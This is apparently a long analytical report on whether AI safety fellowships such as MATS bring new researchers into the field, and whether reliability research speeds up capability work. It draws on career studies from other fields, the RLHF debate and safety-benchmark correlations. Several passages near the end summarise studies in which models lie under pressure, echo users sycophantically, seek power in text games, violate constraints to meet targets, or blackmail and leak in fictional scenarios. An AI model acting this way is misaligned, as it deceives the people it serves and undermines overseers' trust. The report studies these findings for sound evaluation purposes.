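|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 54 |
| 37% | 52 | 46 |
| 50% | 36 | 30 |
| 60% | 24 | 18 |
| 70% | 12 | 6 |
| 80% | 0 | −6 |

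Each change of 10 percentage points in the share who would have done alignment research anyway changes the estimate by 12 people. The second row uses 37%, the share of the winter 2023–24 cohort who expected to be doing alignment research anyway, and gives 52 additional researchers. At 70%, which is plausible for applicants this committed, the same cohort and 80% placement rate give only 12. The negative number in the last row would mean that the programme discouraged some people from doing alignment research.

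An error in the placement rate matters just as much. If only 57% of fellows enter the field, as in the example of alumni who did not answer the survey, and 50% would have entered it anyway, the fellowship adds about eight people instead of 36. The 50% here means half of all 120 fellows. Assuming instead that half of the 96 successful fellows would have entered the field anyway gives 48 additional people.

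The calculation also counts everyone who enters the field as an addition to it. Where qualified applicants outnumber posts, a fellow may get a job that would otherwise have gone to another safety researcher. If that were true of half the 36 additional people, the field would grow by only 18. The employer might still get a better researcher. This displacement is most likely in junior posts, and least likely when alumni start organisations or bring their own funding.

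The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as helping people who would have entered the field anyway to start sooner. If a fellowship saves each of the 60 such fellows six months, the field gains 30 years of work. If the 36 additional people each stay for five years, they add 180 years. Under these assumptions, speeding people up matters much less than bringing in new ones, but with only six new people the two effects would be equal.

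Fellowships also take up mentors' time. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. The field is short of experienced supervisors, so the research they give up could be valuable.

### A study of applicants near the cut-off

The missing study would compare the later careers of people who narrowly got into a fellowship and people who narrowly missed out. Luck plays a large part in who gets a place near the cut-off, so the two groups should be about equally able and equally keen on the field. A sudden difference in their careers at the cut-off would then be due to the fellowship. Economists have used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study research grants in other fields.

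The choice of cut-off matters. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for empirical research as 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S, where R is research skills, T is technical execution and S is soft skills. It reduced R by up to 40% for applicants whose experience had little to do with the chosen research. The roughly 600 highest scorers went on to the mentors.

This cutoff is a poor place for the study, even though a tiny difference in score decided who advanced. MATS found that mentors almost never ranked anyone from the bottom tenths of the 600 who advanced, so people just above the line had nearly as little chance of a place as those just below it. The study would be comparing two groups who almost all missed the fellowship.

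The better cut-off is the point where a mentor's offers stop and the waiting list begins. In summer 2026, that put about 120 applicants on one side and 63 on the other. The study should compare people ranked by the same mentor, because some mentors attract much stronger applicants than others. It should also record which mentors each applicant preferred, since those preferences affect the final offers.

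MATS's analysis suggests that luck matters at this stage. Information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test that helped applicants get in did not predict those ratings. This makes it harder to pick the best applicants, but it helps the study. The researchers should still check that people on either side of the line had similar degrees, publications and earlier fellowships, because the comparison would be unfair if those above it had many more papers.

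A lottery would give a cleaner comparison. Each mentor could name a few applicants who seemed equally good, and MATS could draw lots for the last place. Mentors would lose little, because they can't reliably predict which of these applicants would do best.

Some people on the waiting list will eventually become fellows, because MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply and regularly accepts people after several attempts. Suppose that three years later 70% of those who received an offer and 55% of those on the waiting list work in AI safety, a difference of 15 percentage points. If 95% of the first group and 20% of the second had attended MATS by then, a difference of 75 points, the estimated effect of attending is 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 points. This assumes that an offer changes careers only by leading people to attend.

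The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. The example of 36 additional researchers assumes a difference of 30 points, between 80% and 50%. A simple comparison with about 36 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, so one cohort might be enough. Detecting a difference between 70% and 55% would take about 160 people in each group. With 63 people per waiting list, that means three cohorts, which MATS now runs in a year. A regression discontinuity would need more people, because it must also account for applicants' quality changing gradually down the ranking.

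The researchers should use job histories and publications, not a voluntary survey, to find out what people do. They should decide in advance what counts as AI safety, and record whether each person's main work is on capability, reliability, both or neither. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know which applicants received offers. Following people for at least three years would also keep the researchers from mistaking fellowship extensions and short grants for lasting careers.

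Even a well-run study would measure the effect only for borderline applicants. A mentor's first choice might gain less from MATS because they have plenty of other offers, or more because they make better use of the mentor. The study would also compare MATS with whatever else applicants could find, including other fellowships. If most people on the waiting list went to Anthropic's programme instead, MATS might appear to have little effect even if fellowships as a whole brought many people into the field. Pooling the applicant lists of several programmes would help, because researchers could then identify people who were narrowly rejected by all of them.

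MATS already has application data from five cohorts, the oldest of which took part in 2024. For any cohort whose mentor rankings it also kept, an independent team could look up what the applicants are doing now instead of waiting three years for the first results.

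## Do fellowships and targeted grants change careers in other fields?

Economists have compared people who won research funding with similar people who missed out, though not in machine learning. Winning an American postdoctoral fellowship seems to have raised applicants' chances of staying in publicly funded biomedical research by a few percentage points, while winning a Dutch one had no clear effect. Grants can also change what established scientists study, but in biomedicine this was expensive and the change faded within about five years.

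### How regression discontinuity works

People who win fellowships usually have better careers than rejected applicants, but they were usually stronger applicants to begin with. Regression discontinuity separates the fellowship's effect from that earlier strength by looking for a sudden jump in career outcomes at the funding cut-off. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and funds everyone with at least 70. Five years later, a researcher finds these invented results.

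| Score | Fellowship | Still in research |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | 40% |
| 65 | No | 45% |
| 69 | No | 49% |
| 70 | Yes | 60% |
| 75 | Yes | 65% |
| 80 | Yes | 70% |

On average, 65% of the winners in the table stayed in research, compared with about 45% of the others, a gap of 20 percentage points. But even among rejected applicants, the share who stayed rises by one percentage point with each extra point of score. If that trend continued, 50% of people with a score of 70 would have stayed without a fellowship. With one, 60% stayed, so the fellowship's effect is 10 percentage points. The rest of the gap comes from differences between the applicants.

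Researchers usually estimate both trends at once with the equation Y = a + τD + b₁(S − c)(1 − D) + b₂(S − c)D + e, where Y is the outcome, S is the score, c is the cut-off and τ is the jump. D is 1 for winners and 0 for everyone else, and e covers whatever the equation leaves out. In the example, a is 50, τ is 10 and both slopes, b₁ and b₂, are 1.

The method assumes that people just above and just below the line differ only in whether they won. Applicants must not be able to push their own scores over the line, and the funder has to follow the ranking. If the funder follows it loosely, researchers can use a "fuzzy" version, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of an award. *Early-career setback and future career impact* uses this version for a funding threshold, and a study of MATS's waiting list would need the same correction.

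### Postdoctoral fellowships in biomedicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, awards fellowships to scientists who have just finished a doctorate. Fellows run their own project in a senior scientist's laboratory. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) tracked the later NIH applications and grants, up to 2015, of people who applied for the fellowships between 1996 and 2008.

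Among all 27,580 applicants, 19.2% of fellows and 8.8% of the others later won a major independent research grant, a gap of 10.4 percentage points. Heggeness and colleagues then dropped the weakest applications, almost none of which had won funding, and matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar review scores. Some versions of the analysis also matched them on the NIH institute they applied to, the funding round and personal characteristics. The gap shrank to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, so more than half of it came from existing differences between fellows and other applicants.

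The remaining effect is still worthwhile. In the narrower sample, 12.2% of applicants without a fellowship later won a major grant, so a gain of 4.6 points is an increase of more than a third. The fellowship also raised the chance of winning any NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 points and reduced the share of people who never applied for one by 7 to 10 points.

A two-year fellowship cost about $120,000 at 2018 rates, so NIH would spend about $2.6 million for each additional person who won a major grant, or $4.6 million using the lower estimate of the fellowship's effect. The true cost may be lower, because NIH grants to senior scientists would have paid some of the fellows anyway.

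The estimates depend on how people are matched. When Heggeness and colleagues matched people exactly by institute and year, and otherwise only by review score, the estimated effect on major grants fell to 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.0, which could easily be chance. An earlier version, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018), estimated the effect at 4.6 to 6.1 points.

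Winning an NIH grant is also a narrow measure of staying in research. Someone who joined a drug company's laboratory, or won a charity's grant instead, counts the same as someone who left science. Fellows had already written a successful NIH application, so some of them may simply have become more likely to apply for NIH grants.

### When officials depart from the ranking

Heggeness and colleagues chose matching over regression discontinuity because NIH funding decisions depend on more than scores. Outside reviewers score each application, then staff at the relevant NIH institute weigh the scores against the institute's priorities, and its director decides. About 12.3% of applications received a decision out of line with their score, and the share ranged from 6.9% to 20.9% across funding rounds.

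Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, argue that regression discontinuity suits many funding programmes badly because staff have discretion over whom to fund. Suppose an institute can fund four of ten applicants, and its staff pass over the fourth-ranked applicant to fund the sixth-ranked, whose topic they prefer. If the sixth-ranked applicant has the better career, the fellowship may have helped, or the staff may have recognised someone promising. Institutes can also move money between rounds, so the funding cutoff may shift after staff have seen the applications.

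Other funders depart much further from review scores. In *Negotiating science funding*, Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues (2025) examined 4,488 applications to a grant competition in Kazakhstan and found that the scores explained little of who won. Organisational closeness to the decision-makers mattered most.

The objection is stronger against the simple version of the method than against the fuzzy version, which allows for considerable discretion as long as the chance of an award still jumps at a line fixed in advance. If NIH staff had departed from the ranking equally often at every score, a departure rate of 12.3% would leave a large jump. But they probably did so mostly near the line, where the method depends on their following the ranking.

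Matching has a different weakness, because it assumes that staff knew nothing important about the applicants beyond what the records show. Ginther and Heggeness found that review scores predicted later success better than the staff's discretionary choices did, which suggests that the staff had little extra insight.

Jacob and Lefgren had earlier used regression discontinuity on NIH postdoctoral fellowships and found that fellows published 20% more over the next five years. Heggeness and colleagues object that Jacob and Lefgren grouped applications by institute and year, although NIH makes its decisions separately in each round.

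### A Dutch grant for research abroad

The Dutch Research Council's Rubicon grant suits the method much better. It pays for people who finished a doctorate within the past year to spend up to two years abroad. Committees rank the applicants, the council funds them in order until the money runs out, and nobody can apply twice. Applicants can't aim for the cut-off, because it depends on how much the higher-ranked projects cost.

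*Getting off to a flying start* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) compared 375 winners just above the line with 498 rejected applicants just below it, all of whom applied between 2005 and 2013. Within five years, 6% of the winners and 14% of the rejected applicants had stopped publishing, a rough sign of leaving academia. But better-ranked applicants were less likely to stop anyway. After accounting for rank, discipline, gender and earlier publications, the difference at the line was less than one percentage point.

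The table puts the main Dutch and American estimates side by side. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Programme | Outcome | People compared | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH fellowship | Won any NIH research grant | 13,653 | +6.3 points | +4.3 to +8.3 |
| NIH fellowship | Won a major independent grant | 13,653 | +4.6 points | +2.8 to +6.4 |
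| Rubicon | Stopped publishing within five years | 796 | −0.8 points | −9.0 to +7.4 |
| Rubicon | Publications over five years | 787 | +1.0 | −1.0 to +3.0 |

The Rubicon study was too small to rule out useful effects. Applicants published about ten papers each over the five years, so a 20% gain like the one Jacob and Lefgren found would be two papers, which is well within the study's margin of error. A nine-point fall in the share who stopped publishing is also just within the margin. When Non and colleagues included applicants further from the funding line, one version of the calculation showed a statistically significant fall of 6.5 points. But they still found no effect when they instead measured whether people had published anything after 2017.

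Non and colleagues suggest that rejected applicants found other ways to start an academic career. The rejected applicants had almost six publications each on average, so many probably had other offers. The result may not apply to every mobility grant. Non and colleagues cite a study of a similar Swiss grant, which found that winners gained co-authors and published in more influential journals. That grant lasted up to three years and was for people with at least a year of postdoctoral experience.

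Rejection can also have different effects on whether researchers stay and how well they do. Non and colleagues describe research by Wang and others on NIH applicants near a funding threshold. Some who narrowly missed funding disappeared from the NIH system, but those who remained later outperformed those who had narrowly won it. A fellowship could therefore keep more people in research even if its winners have weaker records, on average, than the rejected applicants who stay.

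### How much does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

A fellowship can keep someone in research without affecting what they work on, and neither the NIH nor the Rubicon study measured changes of topic. Myers measured them in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by studying NIH competitions that set money aside for narrow subjects. Each competition offered about $2–3 million for work on a subject such as paediatric brain tumours (Myers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, 2019). If scientists applied only when the subject was close to their own, they must have found it hard to change topic. If a bigger budget attracted scientists from more distant subjects, the extra money shows roughly how much funding it takes to get them to switch.

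Myers first measured how similar each scientist's past publications were to each competition's aims. The measure compares the terms in two documents and gives more weight to rare ones, so two texts that both mention the Zika virus score as more similar than two that both mention cells.

Myers then estimated each scientist's chance of applying from this similarity, the money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. Rivals matter because a larger budget attracts more applicants, which makes each one less likely to win. Nobody recorded how many rivals scientists expected, so Myers added up everyone else's predicted chances of applying. Dividing the effect of money by the effect of similarity gives the change of topic that scientists would accept for a given increase in funding.

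The data covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a competition, and scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of them. In one version of the model, Myers found that a typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) affected the decision to apply about four times as much as a typical difference in funding, or almost seven times as much when the model left out the expected rivals. Close matches accounted for most applications. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

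Myers estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

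One of Myers's examples illustrates how small that move is. Suppose a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one of average closeness. The scientist would value the dengue project about as much as the DNA vaccine project with four times the funding.

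These prices may compensate scientists for more than the work of learning a new subject. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted competitions to fill gaps in what the agency funded. Scientists may have avoided some of those subjects because they found them unpromising, in which case they would have wanted extra money to study them even if switching had taken no effort.

Myers also checked whether winners changed their work or only their proposals. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners of targeted grants published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's aims, so they had not merely relabelled old projects. But both differences faded after four to five years. NIH grants last up to five years, so many scientists may have done the funded work and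 then gone back to their old subjects.

Targeted grants can still be good value. Myers found that the scientists who pursued them may have been productive enough to more than offset the extra cost. A funder can also save money by approaching people whose work is already close to the subject. Myers also suggests paying for the switch itself, and knew of no grant from a major scientific funder that did so.

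### Scholarships with a duty to serve

Some programmes contractually require the people they fund to take certain jobs. Under the American government's CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, cybersecurity students receive tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, they must work in an approved security job, usually in government, for as long as they held the scholarship. Anyone who doesn't must repay the money, and the debt can be converted into a student loan.

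The National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024) gives a placement rate of 94%. By October 2023, 4,512 people had graduated, and the National Security Agency had hired more of them than any other employer. Of those who started work between 2012 and 2023, 59% did so within three months of graduating. The government released only 12 students from their obligations between 2014 and 2023.

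The contract helps to explain the 94%, since leaving means taking on a large debt. But the programme also selects people who show a commitment to careers in security. Estimating the programme's effect would require knowing how many similar students took government jobs without a scholarship, which the official figures don't include.

Retention after the obligation ends is a better sign of a lasting change. In a 2023 survey, 51.6% of people who had completed their service within the past year were still in their first job, compared with 31.3% of those who had finished one to eight years earlier. These figures probably understate how many remained in government, because they exclude people who moved to another agency.

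The survey's bigger problem is that many people don't answer it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022) that the earlier surveys had response rates of 32% to 50% between 2014 and 2019. Those rates were too low to establish how long people stayed. If 40% of people had answered the later survey and 31.3% of them were still in their first job, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 13% to 73%. Officials had access to government-wide hiring data but had not used it because of its limitations.

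A duty to serve also puts students at risk if the employer stops hiring. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that federal hiring freezes left many recruits in debt. *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the government reduce uncertainty over hiring and do more to keep the people it recruits. Before students signed up for a similar scholarship in AI reliability, employers would need to commit to creating posts.

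### Does more money buy more research or higher pay?

The effect of funding on a whole field also depends on how many more people can do the work. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each earn $200,000, and funders raise the total wage bill by 10%. If nobody new can enter, employers will bid against one another until pay reaches $220,000. If every 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more people, pay and the number of researchers will each rise by about 5%.

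In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used national survey data on earnings and found that US federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in specialties tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that, because so much of the money went into salaries, the usual calculations overstated the benefits of research policy by 30% to 50%. Companies without federal grants also had to pay scientists more, which discouraged some of their own research.

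In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000), the economist Paul Romer argued that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them. He proposed subsidising supply instead, for example by rewarding universities that produced more science graduates and by giving doctoral students fellowships they could take to the university of their choice.

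Goolsbee's finding matters most in the short run, when the number of trained people is nearly fixed. Romer's remedy takes longer and works only if universities have room to expand. Biomedicine is an example of how long this can take. The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, and the number of new American biomedical doctorates rose by a third between 2000 and 2008, which Heggeness and colleagues attribute to the extra money.

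Both arguments apply somewhat differently to reliability research than to science as a whole. A funder can hire capability researchers to work on robustness, so the number working on robustness can grow quickly even if the total supply of machine learning researchers is fixed. Goolsbee's problem is more serious for experienced supervisors and verification specialists, who are scarce and take years to train. Romer's argument fits doctoral places in computing, because applications have risen sharply while the number of new students has fallen.

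### What carries over to machine learning?

The American and Dutch results suggest that placement rates are a poor measure of what AI safety fellowships achieve. Most of the NIH fellows' apparent advantage disappeared once researchers compared them with similar applicants, and many rejected Rubicon applicants did well without the grant. MATS relies on mentors' rankings, which makes it more like Rubicon than NIH, so regression discontinuity could work well there. But the Rubicon study had more than 800 people near the cutoff and its estimates still had wide ranges, so a few small cohorts might not give a clear answer.

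Outside pay is much higher in machine learning than in the fields these studies cover. CyberCorps graduates with doctorates earned about $106,000 on average between 2018 and 2023, while OpenAI and Anthropic now advertise research posts starting at $295,000. By 2022, the American government had spent an average of about $132,000 on each CyberCorps scholar. A graduate who left for one of those companies could repay that amount with about eight months of the difference in pay, before tax and interest. A repayment clause might therefore do little to keep machine learning researchers in government, even if it keeps security analysts there.

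High pay in machine learning may also make small fellowships less persuasive. A biomedical postdoc without a fellowship often does similar work at a similar salary on a senior scientist's grant, but a machine learning graduate may have to give up $100,000 a year or more to work outside the large companies. Someone who accepts that pay cut has probably already decided that the subject matters more than the money, which makes it harder to separate the fellowship's effect from selection effects.

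Changing topic is probably cheaper in machine learning than Myers found it to be in biomedicine, where one piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. A researcher who moves from making a language model more capable to testing its reliability can often keep the same software, chips and methods. The rapid growth in safety papers from outside the specialist organisations suggests that many researchers have changed topic without a grant close to $4 million. Moving into formal verification, which takes years of training, is probably more like the change Myers studied.

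The field also changes faster than studies like these can produce results. Heggeness and colleagues counted only grants that people applied for or won at least four years after seeking a fellowship, and Rubicon's main outcomes took five years. If an AI safety programme were evaluated over the same period, the models its first fellows trained on would be long out of date when the results appeared. The pace of change also makes temporary effects more valuable. A grant that moves someone to a new topic for four years may be disappointing in cancer research, but in AI it could cover several generations of models.

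An NIH grant can pay for the equipment and staff a biologist needs to run a laboratory. A grant for AI research can pay for computing time, but not for access to a frontier lab's unreleased models. A fellowship will change little for researchers who need those models unless a company agrees to take part.

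## Does training reliability researchers also speed up capability work?

Some people who train in reliability research later work on capability, and some reliability methods have made AI products much more useful. Both probably speed up capability research, but nobody has measured by how much. The evidence consists of an argument about one method, correlations between benchmark scores, and small counts of where fellowship alumni work. Only the argument is about cause and effect, and it relies heavily on guesses.

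### The case against training more people

A fellow who spends three months studying how language models deceive people learns to run experiments on large models, retrain them and build tests. Capability teams want the same skills and have many more jobs than reliability teams. If a donor pays for the fellowship and a frontier lab then hires the fellow to train larger models, the donor has subsidised the lab's recruitment.

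Research results can have the same effect. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so a method that makes a model behave as intended also makes it easier to sell. Higher sales pay for more chips and attract investors and competitors. Even someone who spends their whole career in reliability research could therefore speed up capability research, leaving less time to solve the problems they work on.

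Suppose a fellowship adds *s* people to reliability research and *c* people to capability research, and a fraction *f* of each reliability researcher's work also advances capability. The fellowship then adds the equivalent of *c* + *fs* capability researchers. Critics think *f* is large, while defenders think it is small and that *c* may even be negative, because some fellows would otherwise have taken capability jobs.

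### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The main example in this debate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

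The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the language model may learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this to cause problems with advanced systems, because people would struggle to judge their actions, and he wanted to study remedies such as having AI systems help with the judging. Studying these remedies required a working basic version, which most machine learning researchers he talked to considered impractical because human ratings are expensive.

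RLHF also solved a commercial problem. A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Training on people's preferences makes it more likely to give a helpful answer and less likely to say something offensive. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

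Christiano defended his work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, his main critic argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy for many people to try, and that people had not noticed how good language models had already become. He thought training on well-written example conversations would have worked almost as well as RLHF.

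Two comparisons might have settled this point, but neither clearly isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had released a model trained on highly rated examples and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the later model was a real but modest improvement, though the two may also have differed in their other training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently been trained without RLHF and behaved too badly to be a good product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained the chatbot poorly even for the simpler method, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

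Both sides eventually estimated the size of the effect. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano agreed this was plausible. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can) one to four weeks closer. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and thought RLHF deserved at least half the credit, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks.

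Another commenter argued that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. But developing RLHF sooner brings forward the commercial benefits as well as the alignment research, so its value depends on what researchers do with the extra time. He conceded that much of the follow-up research had not worked well on the models of the time. It turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Some of the extra time for alignment research was therefore wasted, which weakens his defence.

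### Which safety scores rise with ability?

Funders would like to know in advance which reliability topics overlap most with capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues looked for this overlap in 26 chat models. They compared the models' ranking on general capability, measured by 12 ordinary benchmarks, to their ranking on each safety benchmark.

They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. For *n* models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

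The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
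| Giving answers people are likely to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting automatically generated attacks | GCG | −0.28 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

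For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. They call it safetywashing when developers present capability gains as safety progress.

The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark has this problem. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. The first model scores better only because it answers more questions correctly. Among the chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy,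 while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

Later studies tested behaviour more directly, and most found little connection with ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to make false statements, then asked neutral questions to learn what they believed. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with accurate beliefs but −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a popular measure of general ability and safe behaviour.

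The direction also varies between model families. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger Gemma models resisted attacks better than smaller ones, while larger Llama and Qwen models resisted them less well. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In 12.5% of cases, the larger gpt-oss model behaved unsafely where the smaller one had been safe. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed.

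Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how much such results depend on which models a study includes. In their first set of about 20 models, scores on general-knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the set to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, with wide uncertainty. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) covers some newer models and finds a similarly weak link. Claude Opus 4.8's capability score was 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower.

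These studies suggest that greater capability doesn't reliably bring honesty or resistance to misuse, so reliability researchers still have separate problems to solve. But the studies measure how safety changes as capability rises, so they don't show whether safety research speeds up capability work, which is the objection. A low correlation between capability and safety also doesn't rule out a commercial benefit. For example, better resistance to attacks may let a company release a powerful model sooner, even if it adds nothing to the model's ability.

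### Alumni who move to capability work

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said the big argument for harm concerned safety-minded people helping to train language models, not RLHF itself. The careers of MATS alumni give some idea of how often such people do this work.

Three of the 74 early alumni (4%) who answered MATS's 2024 survey, including late replies, said they were working on capability. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described their work at the same company as "alignment and pretraining". The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would not call capability research. MATS originally reported 7% because it mistakenly included two people from later cohorts.

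Newer figures are higher. A MATS staff member later said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capability job. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS reports for those who finished before 2025, that ratio implies that 10% work on capability. The dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships suggests a lower share. About 4.5% of them work at frontier labs outside the safety teams, and some of those may not do capability research.

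Surveys probably undercount these moves. Fewer than half of the early alumni replied, and people who have left the field have less reason to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. Some may also not want to admit to work that the programme's community disapproves of. If about 13 of the 83 people who never replied were working on capability, the true share among early alumni would be 10%. A survey soon after a fellowship also misses people who join a lab's safety team and move to capability work years later.

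Survey categories can hide a move into capability work. MATS's 2025 survey recorded the type of employer, so it would put someone on a pretraining team and someone on an alignment team at the same lab in the same category. The earlier survey could overcount such moves, because a few members of safety teams ticked both alignment and capability.

Founders are difficult to classify too. According to MATS, 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. The start-ups listed in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* include Apollo Research, which tests models, and Theorem, which worked with Anthropic on verifying software libraries. A start-up that began with a safety aim could later earn most of its money by making AI more useful and still be counted in the 10%.

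### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of fellowships can reply that frontier labs would have filled their capability posts anyway. The lab gains only the difference between the former fellow and the next-best applicant, which may be small for junior engineers and large for exceptional researchers. But if safety posts are just as easy to fill, fellowships also add less to reliability research.

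Some fellows would have worked on capability even without a fellowship. In the earlier example of a cohort of 120, 96 enter AI safety, and 36 of them would not have done so otherwise. At a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capability researcher, another 12 would work on capability. If 20 would have done so without the fellowship, the fellowship reduces the number of capability researchers by eight. It would then speed up capability research only if more than 22% of each additional safety researcher's work also advanced capability (8 ÷ 36). The figure of 20 is invented, but 21% of one MATS cohort had expected to be working at a technology company outside alignment.

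Another defence is that safety is the smaller field, so each new person matters more there. One commenter on a forum post about MATS imagined 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, the ratio of capability to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. But capability research would still have 5% more people, which would be harmful if the time available for safety research matters more than the ratio. Another commenter objected that methods which work only on current models could speed up capability without making later systems safe.

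Reliability researchers inside labs may also influence decisions about training and release. One MATS alumnus who was about to join an Anthropic alignment team hoped the work would inform the company's policies on building more powerful models. The alumnus also wanted engineering experience at a frontier lab, which would be just as useful for capability research. Influence on lab decisions is a plausible benefit, but the alumni surveys did not record whether anyone had changed one.

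It also matters whether faster progress would harm safety research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd, the MATS co-director, says that much of the field's money and staff now goes towards building AI systems that can speed up alignment research more than capability research. This work needs capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the argument that slowing AI would also slow alignment research, since stronger models are better subjects to study and can do some of the research themselves. They still oppose a race, partly because they think it would make effective safety research less likely.

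Funders could avoid much of the problem by choosing topics that overlap little with capability work. Proving that a program can't write outside its own memory makes the program safer without making any AI model more capable. Testing a finished model for dangerous failures doesn't improve its general ability either, though the developer can use the results to improve the product. Even verification has some overlap, because a proof assistant can automatically check a model's reasoning, and developers can use those checks to train models in mathematics.

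Research on supervising very capable systems, known as scalable oversight, is a riskier choice for a donor. Ren and colleagues found that people increasingly used the term for work on improving models' mathematics. The topic may still be worth funding, but more of the benefit is likely to go to capability.

### Evidence that would decide between the two sides

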